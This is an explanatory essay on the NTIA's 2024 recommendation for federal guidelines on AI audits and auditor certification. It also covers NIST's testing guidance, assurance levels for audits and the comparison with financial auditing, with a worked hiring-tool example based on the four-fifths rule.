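# The NTIA recommendation for federal guidance on AI audits and auditors

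## The 2024 report and its accountability framework

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that federal agencies work with outside stakeholders to write guidelines for AI audits and auditors. NTIA uses "AI audit" to mean an independent evaluation of an AI system against open criteria. The guidelines would cover how to design an audit, what to examine, what standards to apply and how to certify auditors.

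NTIA works mostly on broadband and radio spectrum, but by law it is also the President's main adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it wrote about AI in that role. It cannot order another agency to write guidelines, and it cannot make a company open its models to an auditor. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), the recommendations would probably inform decisions by Congress and the executive branch in the following months. Alan Davidson, then NTIA's administrator, told reporters that some of the recommendations needed no new law. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were already looking at AI in their own fields and could add auditing to that work.

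The recommendation came out of a public consultation. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions about ways to hold companies answerable for the risks of AI. NTIA published it on 13 April and accepted comments until 12 June. It received more than 1,440, about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or their representatives. Industry supplied roughly 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%.

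NTIA published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with Ellen P. Goodman as principal author, on 27 March 2024. Nearly half of the individual commenters were alarmed that AI developers were training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit (Goodman 2024). NTIA left that subject largely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The total number of comments is therefore a poor measure of public interest in audits. Goodman drew the arguments about auditing mainly from the institutional comments.

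### The accountability chain

Goodman defined AI accountability as holding entities answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or deploy, and described it as a chain from information to evaluation to consequences.

Information means documentation, disclosure and access. A developer records where its training data came from, what tests it ran and where the system performs badly. It discloses some of this in a form that suits the reader, such as a technical file for a regulator or a plain-language label for the public. It also gives evaluators access to what a document cannot replace, such as the data, the code or the model itself, with protections for privacy, trade secrets and security. Information has to move both ways between the developer and the company that deploys the model, because the developer knows the intended uses, while the deployer learns how the system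 affects actual customers and may have altered the model.

Evaluators use this material to judge the system. Outsiders can run some tests without the company's help, but a thorough evaluation often requires inside access. Commenters named the lack of such access as one of the main barriers to accountability.

Courts can impose consequences by awarding damages, regulators by enforcing the law, and buyers by choosing another product. Goodman cited Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products, as a model of how certification might help buyers recognise trustworthy systems.

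Goodman calls the information and the evaluations together "accountability inputs". A related term, AI assurance, refers to information and evaluation that give people justified confidence that a system works as claimed and in a trustworthy way. Inputs alone do not make anyone answerable, because a company can publish a frank account of a bad system and keep selling it.

An employer might screen job applications with software that rejects qualified applicants of one race more often than others. If the employer never mentions the software, a rejected applicant has no reason to suspect it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote in its comment that a plaintiff may not know whether an AI system played a part in the decision, let alone what data it was trained on. If the employer does disclose the software, the applicant still has no evidence of discrimination until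 somebody compares its decisions across groups. Even if an auditor finds a disparity, little changes if no regulator acts on it, the employer and the software vendor blame each other in court, and the vendor's other customers never hear about it.

The accountability chain has worked in easier cases. In 2015 the FTC took action against sellers who claimed their phone apps could detect melanoma from photographs of moles. It alleged deception, and a settlement barred the sellers from making deceptive health claims. The case was easier because the sellers had made a specific public claim and the law already prohibited false ones, whereas the rejected applicant seldom has anything so clear to challenge.

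NTIA concentrated on the framework's inputs. Goodman treated the design of AI liability as largely out of scope, leaving it to courts, agencies and legislatures to work out over time. As a result, consequences are the least developed part of the framework.

### What counts as an audit

In the glossary, Goodman defined an AI audit as "an evaluation of performance and/or process against transparent criteria". Goodman noted that companies sometimes speak of auditing their own systems or hiring a contractor to do it, but reserved the word for independent evaluations.

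The narrower form of audit, claim validation, checks only whether what a developer or deployer says about a system is true. The result tends to be close to a yes or a no, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims, as the melanoma case showed. But claim validation checks little when a developer makes few claims. The broader form, a criteria-based audit, measures the system against standards set independently of the developer's claims. It may cover a single question, such as whether a lending model discriminates unlawfully, or everything from data quality to the company's internal controls.

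Three other kinds of checking overlap with audits. In a self-assessment, a company examines its own system. Its staff can see all the relevant material, and Goodman judged that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time and that auditors would therefore often start from them. But people tend to be lenient with their own work, and companies often keep the results private. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest. The software trade group BSA warned that companies may look less hard for problems if government forces them to publish their internal assessments.

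Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which testers attack a system to find flaws, for example by trying to make it produce harmful or discriminatory answers. They often work with the system's developer. The testers don't need an agreed standard for passing, so a clean result means only that a particular team found no flaws with the time and access it had.

A conformity assessment shows that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Goodman treated an audit as the broader concept. A conformity assessment needs a specification, but an auditor can work without an agreed standard, and may then have to weigh several factors and explain how they weighed them.

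### The eight recommendations

NTIA made eight recommendations and sorted them into guidance, support and regulatory requirements.

| Group | Recommendation | What it asks of the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Audits and auditors | Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors together with stakeholders |
| Guidance | 2. Disclosure and access | Improve standard disclosures, for instance through model cards or AI "nutrition labels" |
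| Guidance | 3. Liability rules and standards | Recommend how existing liability rules apply to AI, and supplement them where needed |
| Support | 4. People and tools | Invest in test datasets, computing power, trained staff, access tools and international standards work |
| Support | 5. Research | Develop better evaluation methods, tools for giving evaluators access, and ways to trace the origin of content |
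| Regulatory requirements | 6. Audits and other independent evaluations | Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Regulatory requirements | 7. Cross-sectoral capacity | Build expertise that serves all sectors, which could include registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits |
| Regulatory requirements | 8. Contracting | Make federal suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound AI governance and assurance practices |

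Policymakers could take up any of these separately, Goodman wrote. An agency can therefore write the audit guidelines without waiting for Congress to decide whether to require audits. The recommendation included tasks that Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, had already assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance.

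Several of the other recommendations depend on the guidelines, the sixth most of all. In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, complained about proposed rules that required "some form of audit or compliance, but without clear guidance". Goodman agreed this was a problem. If a regulator requires an audit without defining the term, a company can comply with a very superficial one.

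Under the eighth recommendation, federal suppliers would follow standards and risk management practices that agencies recognise, and the audit guidelines would also help agencies decide which ones to recognise. A public registry of audits would be of limited use if every auditor measured something different. Goodman left open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. A court deciding such a case would want a description of a competent audit.

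Auditors in turn depend on the other recommendations, because they need test data and the documentation that better disclosure would produce. Checking a lending model for discrimination, for example, may require personal data about loan applicants, which an outside evaluator will rarely have.

### The dispute over required audits

The guidelines drew little opposition, but people disagreed over whether audits should be mandatory. In its announcement, NTIA (2024) said that agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk AI. Goodman was more cautious, saying that agencies should require evaluations "as needed" and that high-risk systems should undergo them "in some circumstances". Davidson gave Roll Call and other outlets the example of systems that directly affect physical safety or health, and added that high risk would differ by sector, as Axios (2024) reported. Goodman conceded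 that it is hard to tell which systems are high-risk without knowing how people will use them.

Industry commenters disagreed about what should be mandatory. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, favoured voluntary measures, while the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wanted mandatory audits. But the AI developer Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on testing but supported licences for future models with very high capabilities. The accounting firm PwC proposed that companies either disclose an outside assessment or explain that they had not had one. BSA wanted internal impact assessments to be mandatory for high-risk systems and independent audits to be optional. The Software & Information Industry Association, in SIIA (2023), asked for stricter accountability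 for systems that threaten legal rights or public safety than for those that filter spam or recommend films. It also wanted government guidance and sector-by-sector oversight of high-risk systems.

Opponents of a mandate first cited the lack of standards. The HR Policy Association, which represents corporate personnel departments, told NTIA that no mature and accepted standards existed for evaluating bias and fairness in AI. BSA warned that auditors without common standards would use different benchmarks, so audit quality would vary widely. A weak audit can also do harm by making a bad system look trustworthy. Goodman and Julia Trehu had coined the term "audit-washing" for this in a 2023 law review article.

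Auditors were also scarce. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, counted only a few individuals and organisations with the expertise to audit the most advanced models, and the software company Databricks thought the field too immature to support mandatory outside audits. Davidson told Roll Call that building a working audit system, with a workforce large enough to allow some independence, could take years.

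Commenters disagreed about how burdensome the cost of audits would be. The Chamber of Commerce put it at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, said the money goes to technical experts, legal and standards experts, people who understand the setting in which the system operates, making and labelling test data, and computing. The Certification Working Group replied that audit costs are modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both can be right, since an amount that is minor for a large developer could put a start-up out of business. Goodman cited the Chamber's estimate in a footnote that does not specify the size of company or the kind of audit, so it cannot show how much of a burden an audit would be for any particular firm.

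Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a different objection in *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), a notice from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Omaar argued that policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, and that audit rules would divert the money to "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar also considered voluntary frameworks better able to adapt to a fast-changing technology and more effective at dealing with its risks. This argument would apply even if audit standards were settled and auditors plentiful.

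The case for mandating audits is that companies may not commission rigorous ones voluntarily. Protofect, a firm that commented on the request, saw few incentives to commission an outside audit unless the law or a client demands it. Another commenter, Farley, suggested that market pressure, if it has any effect, favours lax audits. A client that just wants a certificate has reason to prefer a less demanding auditor. Goodman also quoted a framework in which three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, reject any regime that depends on voluntary compliance. These groups only partly support NTIA's position, because they also criticise reliance on audits, especially those that companies carry out themselves or buy from contractors, on the grounds that such audits strengthen the industry's leaders and overburden small businesses. Distrust of self-regulation can therefore support direct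 regulation with a minor role for auditors, as well as mandatory audits.

Goodman collected several proposals from the comments for reducing the cost of audits. A standards board could develop modular audit standards once, so that each sector would not have to pay to develop its own. Auditors could use technical tools to run specific queries on a company's data without receiving the data itself, an arrangement known as structured transparency. They could also build on the company's existing assessments. Trade associations or government could help smaller firms comply. Goodman gave no estimates of the savings from these measures.

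NTIA accepted that standards and auditors were in short supply, but treated this as a reason to require audits. Goodman wrote that audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible and that requirements "may need delayed implementation", but that "forcing functions" would make the field mature faster. The reasoning is that a legal duty to audit guarantees auditors paying work, which gives people a reason to train for it and companies a reason to help finish the standards. This is reasonable for the supply of auditors but less convincing for standards, because a deadline that arrives before they are ready would produce the uneven audits that BSA warned about. Goodman asked auditors to disclose their methods and their criteria for independence during that interim period, so that others could evaluate them. The recommendation does not include a date for a delayed requirement to take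 effect or a test for deciding when the field is ready.

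## Audit methods and NIST's work on them

Without waiting for finished standards, Goodman described what an audit should cover. The 2024 report names five things for an auditor to examine, though Goodman warned that the list was incomplete. Most of them match action items in the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to finding and controlling the risks of AI systems. The right-hand column below applies the five items to software that screens job applications.

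| Element | What the auditor asks | Example for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Claim substantiation | Is the system fit for its intended, likely or actual use? Do its performance, processes and controls match the claims? | Does it agree with recruiters as often as the vendor advertises? |
| Performance to acceptable risk levels | Has the system reduced the risks to everyone affected far enough, according to independent evaluators or suitable benchmarks? | Does it reject one group of applicants much more often than another? |
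| Data quality | Does the data have a known origin, and is it sound, relevant, broad enough and properly governed? | Do the past hiring records cover enough applicants from each group? |
| Process controls | Does the company consult affected people, monitor the system, fix new risks and have someone with authority outside the project review it? | Who would notice a shift in rejection rates, and could that person withdraw the tool? |
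| Communication | Do the records let an evaluator answer the questions above? Do affected people get plain disclosures and outputs they can question? Does the company report incidents? | Can a rejected applicant learn that software scored the application? |

An auditor who follows this list has to study the company as well as the software. A screening tool may pass every test in January but do badly in June because the applicants have changed. For reasons like this, commenters strongly supported repeating evaluations throughout a system's life.

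The report sets two minimums for an audit. In the main discussion, Goodman accepted the first element alone when an audit only validates claims. The formal recommendation is stricter and adds that "regardless of claims made", an audit should apply substantive criteria developed with broad stakeholder input. On a strict reading, an audit that only validates claims would not meet the guidelines that NTIA wanted agencies to write.

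### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects 60 from group A and 42 from group B. The vendor claims only that the tool agrees with human recruiters 90% of the time. An auditor asks recruiters to judge the same 200 applications and finds that they agree with the tool on 180. The claim is true, so the tool passes a claim validation.

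An auditor working from independent criteria would also compare the selection rates by dividing 42% by 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.70. If the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.80, the auditor flags the tool. The tool would have had to select at least 48 people from group B to meet that criterion.

The 0.80 figure is the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the rule, as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *What is the Four-Fifths Rule?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes it as a rough trigger for further investigation. The rule does not settle whether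 an employer broke the law. An employer whose tool falls below the threshold can still defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires, and meeting the threshold does not prevent an employer from losing a discrimination case.

The rule may not survive in its present form. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. If the EEOC withdraws them, auditors can still calculate the ratio, but they will need another reason for using 0.80 as the threshold.

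The vendor's 90% is also a poor guide to the source of the disparity. Suppose all 20 disagreements concern group B applicants whom the recruiters would have selected and the tool rejected. The recruiters would then have chosen 60 people from group A and 62 from group B, and the tool alone would have created the gap. Alternatively, the disagreements might cancel out within each group, so that the recruiters also chose 60 and 42 and the tool reproduced an existing gap. Overall agreement is 90% in both cases, but an auditor who breaks it down by group can recognise the first, because agreement is 100% for group A and 80% for group B.

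### Yes-or-no findings and wider judgements

Both audits of the hiring tool give a yes-or-no result because the thresholds were set beforehand, at 90% by the vendor and four-fifths by the agencies. Most of Goodman's five elements have no such threshold. An auditor may find well-documented training data, careful monthly monitoring, a selection ratio of 0.70 and no notice to applicants, and must then decide how much each finding should count.

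ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria, told NTIA that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are. This would protect auditors, since a measurement is easier to defend in court than a judgement about whether a company consulted enough people, but it would also push them towards questions with easy answers. The security firm Trail of Bits preferred testing verifiable claims to using accepted benchmarks, but the result then depends on what the company chooses to claim.

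An audit needs a fuller report when it weighs several factors because there is no consensus standard, meaning a technical standard agreed through a recognised standards body. PwC told NTIA that every audit report should specify the type of assurance, the scope of the procedures and the framework behind them. Reporting only that the hiring tool "passed" would mislead a buyer, whereas reporting "agreed with recruiters on 180 of 200 applications; selection rates by group not examined" would show the buyer what the audit had not covered.

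### The limits of technical standards

Standards could settle some of these choices in advance. Commenters wanted them for data quality, fairness, security, documentation and many other areas. Goodman agreed that standards were vital but had three caveats about relying on the usual process for setting them.

The first was immaturity. Developers in different industries had not agreed on common terms, let alone common tests, and Goodman thought the problem might be worst for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. An auditor of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, but a foundation model may be used in thousands of products, and its developer cannot foresee them all.

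Goodman's second caveat was that many standards set no threshold of acceptable risk. A standard may explain how to measure bias without setting a limit on it. This flexibility keeps the standard usable as the technology changes, but a company can comply with it and still run a system that most people would consider unfair. The Center for Democracy & Technology observed that a bias standard may have to specify how much performance can vary by race or gender. Standards bodies hesitate to make such decisions. Goodman doubted that they were equipped to and concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements would have to set the norms. The four-fifths rule is an example of a threshold set by the government.

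Industry also dominates the bodies that write standards. Goodman wanted civil society groups and people affected by AI to take part, but identified practical obstacles. Standards published jointly by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, usually take about three years from first proposal to publication. At least one draft, on assessing the impact of AI systems, was available only to ISO/IEC members or through a national member body.

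Finished standards cost money too. Goodman added up the prices of the standards that commenters had cited, ten from ISO/IEC and one from IEEE, and the total was more than $1,700. One of them, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that audit AI management systems. The total is small compared with the Chamber of Commerce's estimate for an audit, so it will hardly deter an auditing firm. But it may well deter a tenants' group or a job applicant who wants to check an auditor's criteria, and revised editions add to the cost.

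Goodman proposed that auditors disclose their methods as an interim remedy, with the longer-term aim of standardising them where appropriate. In the hiring example, disclosure would let a reader notice that an auditor never compared the two groups. It would not show whether 0.70 is acceptable, and it helps only if somebody competent reads the report. Goodman also noted that trade secrets may prevent others from repeating an audit.

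The White House was less open about its own tests in 2026. On 3 August it announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Security may justify withholding some test questions, since a developer could train a model to answer them. That is a weaker reason for withholding the whole framework, which outsiders need to judge what a good result means.

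### From the executive order to the zero drafts

NIST has produced a good deal of guidance on testing since 2023 but much less on auditing, although it was originally assigned both. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, 2023) gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to launch "an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". The initiative was to focus on capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

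This was a narrower job than the one NTIA later described. NIST had to launch an initiative by the deadline, not finish a set of guidelines. The order's emphasis on dangerous capabilities fits an advanced general-purpose model much better than a hiring tool, whose main danger is unfairness. Another clause required NIST to write red-teaming procedures, but these were for developers to use on their own models.

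President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than ten months after NTIA published its report. This ended the order's instruction to NIST to work on auditing, but NIST kept its general authority to write voluntary guidance. The revocation did not by itself withdraw what NIST had already published.

The main surviving document is the *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, which the order had also required. The profile, a finished companion to the Risk Management Framework, covers 12 risks of systems that generate text, images and other content, and lists just over 200 suggested actions. One suggestion is that the people who run structured feedback exercises on a model should not be directly involved in developing it. An auditor can turn such suggestions into questions about a company's process controls. However, NIST wrote the profile as risk management guidance for organisations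 that build or use generative AI, and it gives auditors no procedure for gathering evidence and no criteria for passing.

In 2025 NIST began its "zero drafts" project, which responds more directly to Goodman's complaints about standards. NIST staff write a preliminary text with public input, then offer it to a private standards body as a starting point. This lets people who do not belong to ISO/IEC comment early and for free. The first topics included documentation of models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST published an outline on testing that year. An auditor might use it to plan an evaluation, but it has no authority as a standard unless a standards body adopts a version of it, which requires the body's members to agree. The project could later supply criteria for audits, which would be more useful to an auditor than another list of risks.

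### Guidance on benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for testing advanced AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an automated evaluation, software gives these to the model and scores its answers.

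CAISI arranged the practices in the order an evaluator would need them. The evaluator first decides what to find out and picks benchmarks that measure it, then sets up and runs the tests, and finally analyses and reports the results. CAISI wrote mainly for technical staff, including third-party evaluators, but also for people who use evaluation reports when buying AI systems. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

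The draft's guidance on automated benchmarks is useful to auditors checking performance claims. CAISI acknowledged that these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and promised voluntary guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. An auditor also has to find out whether managers act on bad results, which no benchmark of the model can show.

A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistical analysis of benchmark results. A benchmark score describes a model's answers to one set of questions, but a buyer usually wants to know how the model would do on similar questions outside the set. NIST researchers call this generalised accuracy. They estimated it with generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate the difficulty of individual questions from the ability of the model. In tests on 22 advanced language models and three common benchmarks, the method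 in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An auditor would still need other guidance to decide what to test and what score is good enough.

In the hiring example, the ratio of 0.70 from 200 applicants is only an estimate of how the tool treats applicants in general. If those 200 are a random sample, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.93. The auditor can be fairly confident that the tool favours group A. But the interval includes the 0.80 threshold, so the sample does not establish that the tool's long-run ratio is below it. A careful auditor would report the interval and ask for more data, even though the observed ratio fails the criterion.

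### NIST's own tests and the uplift draft

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which it tests AI models itself. It uses exclusive data to grade them in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It starts with large vision language models, which work with both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

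Keeping the test data private addresses a weakness of public benchmarks. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. An auditor can't easily rule this out when a developer presents a high score on a public test, so a score from NIST on unseen data would be better evidence.

NIST has tested the accuracy of commercial facial recognition software since 2002, and Goodman pointed out that the tests revealed differences in accuracy by race and gender. Discrimination auditors look for similar differences, so government testing can do part of an auditor's job. The new programme gives auditors test results they may be able to use, but it does not include instructions for conducting an audit. Its first subjects also have little to do with hiring or lending.

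The latest document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is dated 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and CAISI had by then become CAISSI. Uplift means the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how well people with the system and people without it do the same task. A model may answer biology questions very well but add little to what a novice can do in a laboratory, so uplift can be a better measure of danger than a benchmark score.

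NIST SP 2400-801 is an initial public draft, and CAISSI is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the draft's recommendations are provisional. It is testing guidance on a subject close to the dangerous capabilities that Executive Order 14110 singled out. It would be clearly useful to an auditor checking a developer's claim that its model gives little help to would-be attackers, but of almost no use in auditing the hiring tool.

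### How much assurance an audit gives

NIST's testing documents leave open how far a reader should trust an audit as a whole. Two auditors can use the same criterion and report the same result after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes a scale for rating how far to trust audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The paper recommends that auditors use secure access to non-public information both to verify these companies' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. This combines claim validation with a criteria-based audit.

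The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors need more access and rely less on trust. At AAL-1, they examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

The same distinction can apply to audits of the hiring tool, although the scale was not designed for them, even if every auditor applies the four-fifths rule correctly. An auditor might calculate the 0.70 ratio from a spreadsheet the vendor supplied. If the vendor had left out some rejected applicants from group B, the true ratio would be lower, and the auditor could not tell. An auditor who took the records directly from the employer's system could catch the omission, and one with continuing access could also see whether the vendor changed the tool after the audit.

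Higher levels cost more and expose more confidential material, so requiring AAL-4 for every system would make little sense. The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so a company could receive a high-level audit that finds its safety practices poor. A buyer would need to know both the assurance level and the result, and someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

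## Auditor qualifications and certification

The 2024 report gives only an outline of who should conduct AI audits. Goodman wrote that auditors should have both subject-matter and assurance experience and should reflect the diversity of the people an AI system affects.

For the hiring tool, subject-matter experience would include the statistics of selection rates and some employment law. Assurance experience means skill in gathering and testing evidence, such as checking that the vendor's spreadsheet includes every rejected applicant. One person will rarely have both, and Goodman wanted audit teams to draw on several disciplines. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, had suggested combining technical experts, social scientists, human rights specialists and members of affected communities. That would be a large team for a small audit, and Goodman set no minimum size.

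Qualified auditors were hard to find. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told NTIA there was a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI practices and the number ready to do the work. Anthropic noted that talent was concentrated in private AI labs, which left less capacity for independent evaluation. Goodman proposed investing in training students in statistics, machine learning, engineering and perhaps the humanities.

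The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wanted AI auditors to have professional licences, ethical standards and outside quality control such as peer review and inspection, and Goodman adopted its wording. ForHumanity added that certified auditors should be liable for false assurance and able to keep audit material confidential. Both organisations have a stake in the matter, since the AICPA's members already work under such rules and ForHumanity offers its own certificates, including one that trains auditors to look for risks to people with disabilities.

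Goodman was tentative about certification. The formal recommendation says that work on the guidelines "would likely include" auditor certifications and ways for regulators to recognise suitable ones. Part of the reason for certifying auditors is security, since a certificate could show that somebody has vetted an auditor who will have inside access. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, another commenter, thought government involvement in credentials could reduce the cost and security risks of giving auditors access.

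### People, firms and systems

A vendor might describe its hiring tool as "certified", or the tool's auditor as "certified" or "accredited", but these words can refer to quite different checks.

A professional body certifies a person, usually after an exam. The certificate is evidence of what that person knows, but the person may work for a firm that never reviews its own audits. An accreditation body recognises a firm or laboratory as competent after examining its staff, procedures and impartiality. An accredited firm can still assign a weak team to a job. Certification of an AI system means somebody checked it against a set of requirements, as the Energy Star programme does for appliances. The certification may include little information about who did the checking, and the system may change afterwards.

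The recommendation on auditors concerns people and firms. Goodman separately discussed certification schemes for AI systems and acknowledged that they have difficulty gaining legitimacy. The two issues are connected because a certification label on a hiring tool is worth little if anyone can award it.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Goodman called financial auditing an obvious model for AI assurance, and PwC described it to NTIA as the "gold standard". In the system Goodman outlined, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, recognises accounting standards written by the private Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, sets standards for auditors and polices them. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget.

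| Task | Who does it for US public companies | US counterpart for AI audits, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules for what companies report | FASB, with SEC recognition | No binding federal rules; NIST's risk framework is voluntary |
| Set standards for how auditors work | PCAOB, with SEC approval | None; NIST's guidance mainly concerns testing |
| License individual auditors | State boards of accountancy | No public licence; private credentials only |
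| Register, inspect and discipline audit firms | PCAOB, under SEC oversight | None in operation; California plans a registry |

The lack of a body to inspect AI auditors may matter more than the lack of a licence for them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Andersen's accountants already held licences, and after Enron, Congress added a body that could inspect and punish audit firms. AI auditors have no such body over them, so a careless auditor mainly risks a lawsuit or a bad reputation.

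On this model, some commenters proposed oversight boards that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another proposal would require public companies that develop or deploy AI to assess their controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment, as they already do for financial reporting.

Financial auditors check management's claims against common accounting rules. AI audits can address very different questions, and an inspector needs a standard to judge them by. An AI version of the PCAOB set up today could punish an auditor for fabricating evidence or hiding a conflict of interest. It would have more trouble deciding whether an auditor of a hiring tool should have compared selection rates by group, because no binding standard for AI audits settles that. Goodman noted that the financial audit system has critics but judged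 it relatively effective.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho drew on experience with auditing in several other industries, including pharmaceuticals and aviation. They concluded that it "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation for third-party AI auditors", in a passage Goodman quoted. They also argued that auditors who fear lawsuits or retaliation may investigate less thoroughly, and that professional standards can help by limiting when auditors are liable.

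Raji and co-authors drew their evidence by analogy, from a comparison of institutions in other fields. They did not test whether accredited AI auditors find more faults than unaccredited ones. They also warned that certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct risk becoming "cheap talk" when it is unclear what the auditor checked. The same could happen to an AI auditor's certificate if the exam tests vocabulary rather than the ability to find faults.

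### Strictness and supply

Strict credentials keep out incompetent auditors but can also keep out good ones. A university statistician with no audit licence might still be able to find a gap in a hiring tool's selection rates. Goodman warned that credentials that are too stringent, or that too few bodies control, could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators". Prices could rise as a result, at least in the short term.

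Each added requirement can also shrink the pool of eligible auditors. Suppose 200 firms offer AI audits and half meet each of three requirements: technical skill, audit experience and no business ties to the client. If the requirements are unrelated, only 25 firms would meet all three. The Mozilla Foundation described such a shortage in 2023, when the European Commission was consulting on audits of very large online platforms, writing that few organisations were prepared to do such large audits and that many likely candidates had ties to the industry.

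According to the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, more than 524 companies were working in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The number of companies does not show how many could audit an advanced model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported the argument that making it a profession would help.

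Goodman hoped for an "abundant supply of very independent and qualified auditors" and thought new certification programmes could help, but also wrote that, whether or not auditors have credentials, openness about an audit's methods and goals "may be the most important check on quality".

Disclosure excludes no auditors and lets them start work before any exam exists. But a buyer has to choose an auditor before there is a report to read, and earlier reports help only if clients allowed their release. A report can also describe sound methods that the auditor applied carelessly. Credentials are more useful than disclosure when hiring an auditor, but less useful once the audit is done.

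Certification is also difficult because the technical part of an auditor's job is unsettled. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) states that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An examiner can test whether a candidate knows how to sample records or document evidence, but cannot yet certify mastery of a reliable test for every risk, because some risks have no such test. A strict technical exam could therefore favour methods that soon turn out to be poor.

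### Standards and credentials since 2024

Standards bodies and professional associations have gone ahead without federal guidelines. ISO/IEC 42006, still a draft when Goodman wrote, came out in 2025. It applies to certification bodies, the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company controls its use of AI.

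ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard already covers impartiality, competence and the conduct of audits. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a certification body to ensure that the people who plan, perform and review its audits understand AI and its risks. An accreditation body can use both standards to assess the certification body. This fills part of the gap that Raji and co-authors identified, but only for management system audits.

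An auditor of the hiring vendor's management system would ask whether the company has a policy on bias, whether a named manager is responsible for it and whether staff carry out the checks it requires. The auditor might find twelve monthly reports complete. The vendor could then earn its certificate even though every report showed a selection ratio near 0.70, if its managers had assessed and accepted that risk. Someone testing the model would measure the ratio directly but might never learn that the monthly reports existed. Testing shows how the tool behaves now, while a good management system makes the company more likely to notice when that behaviour changes.

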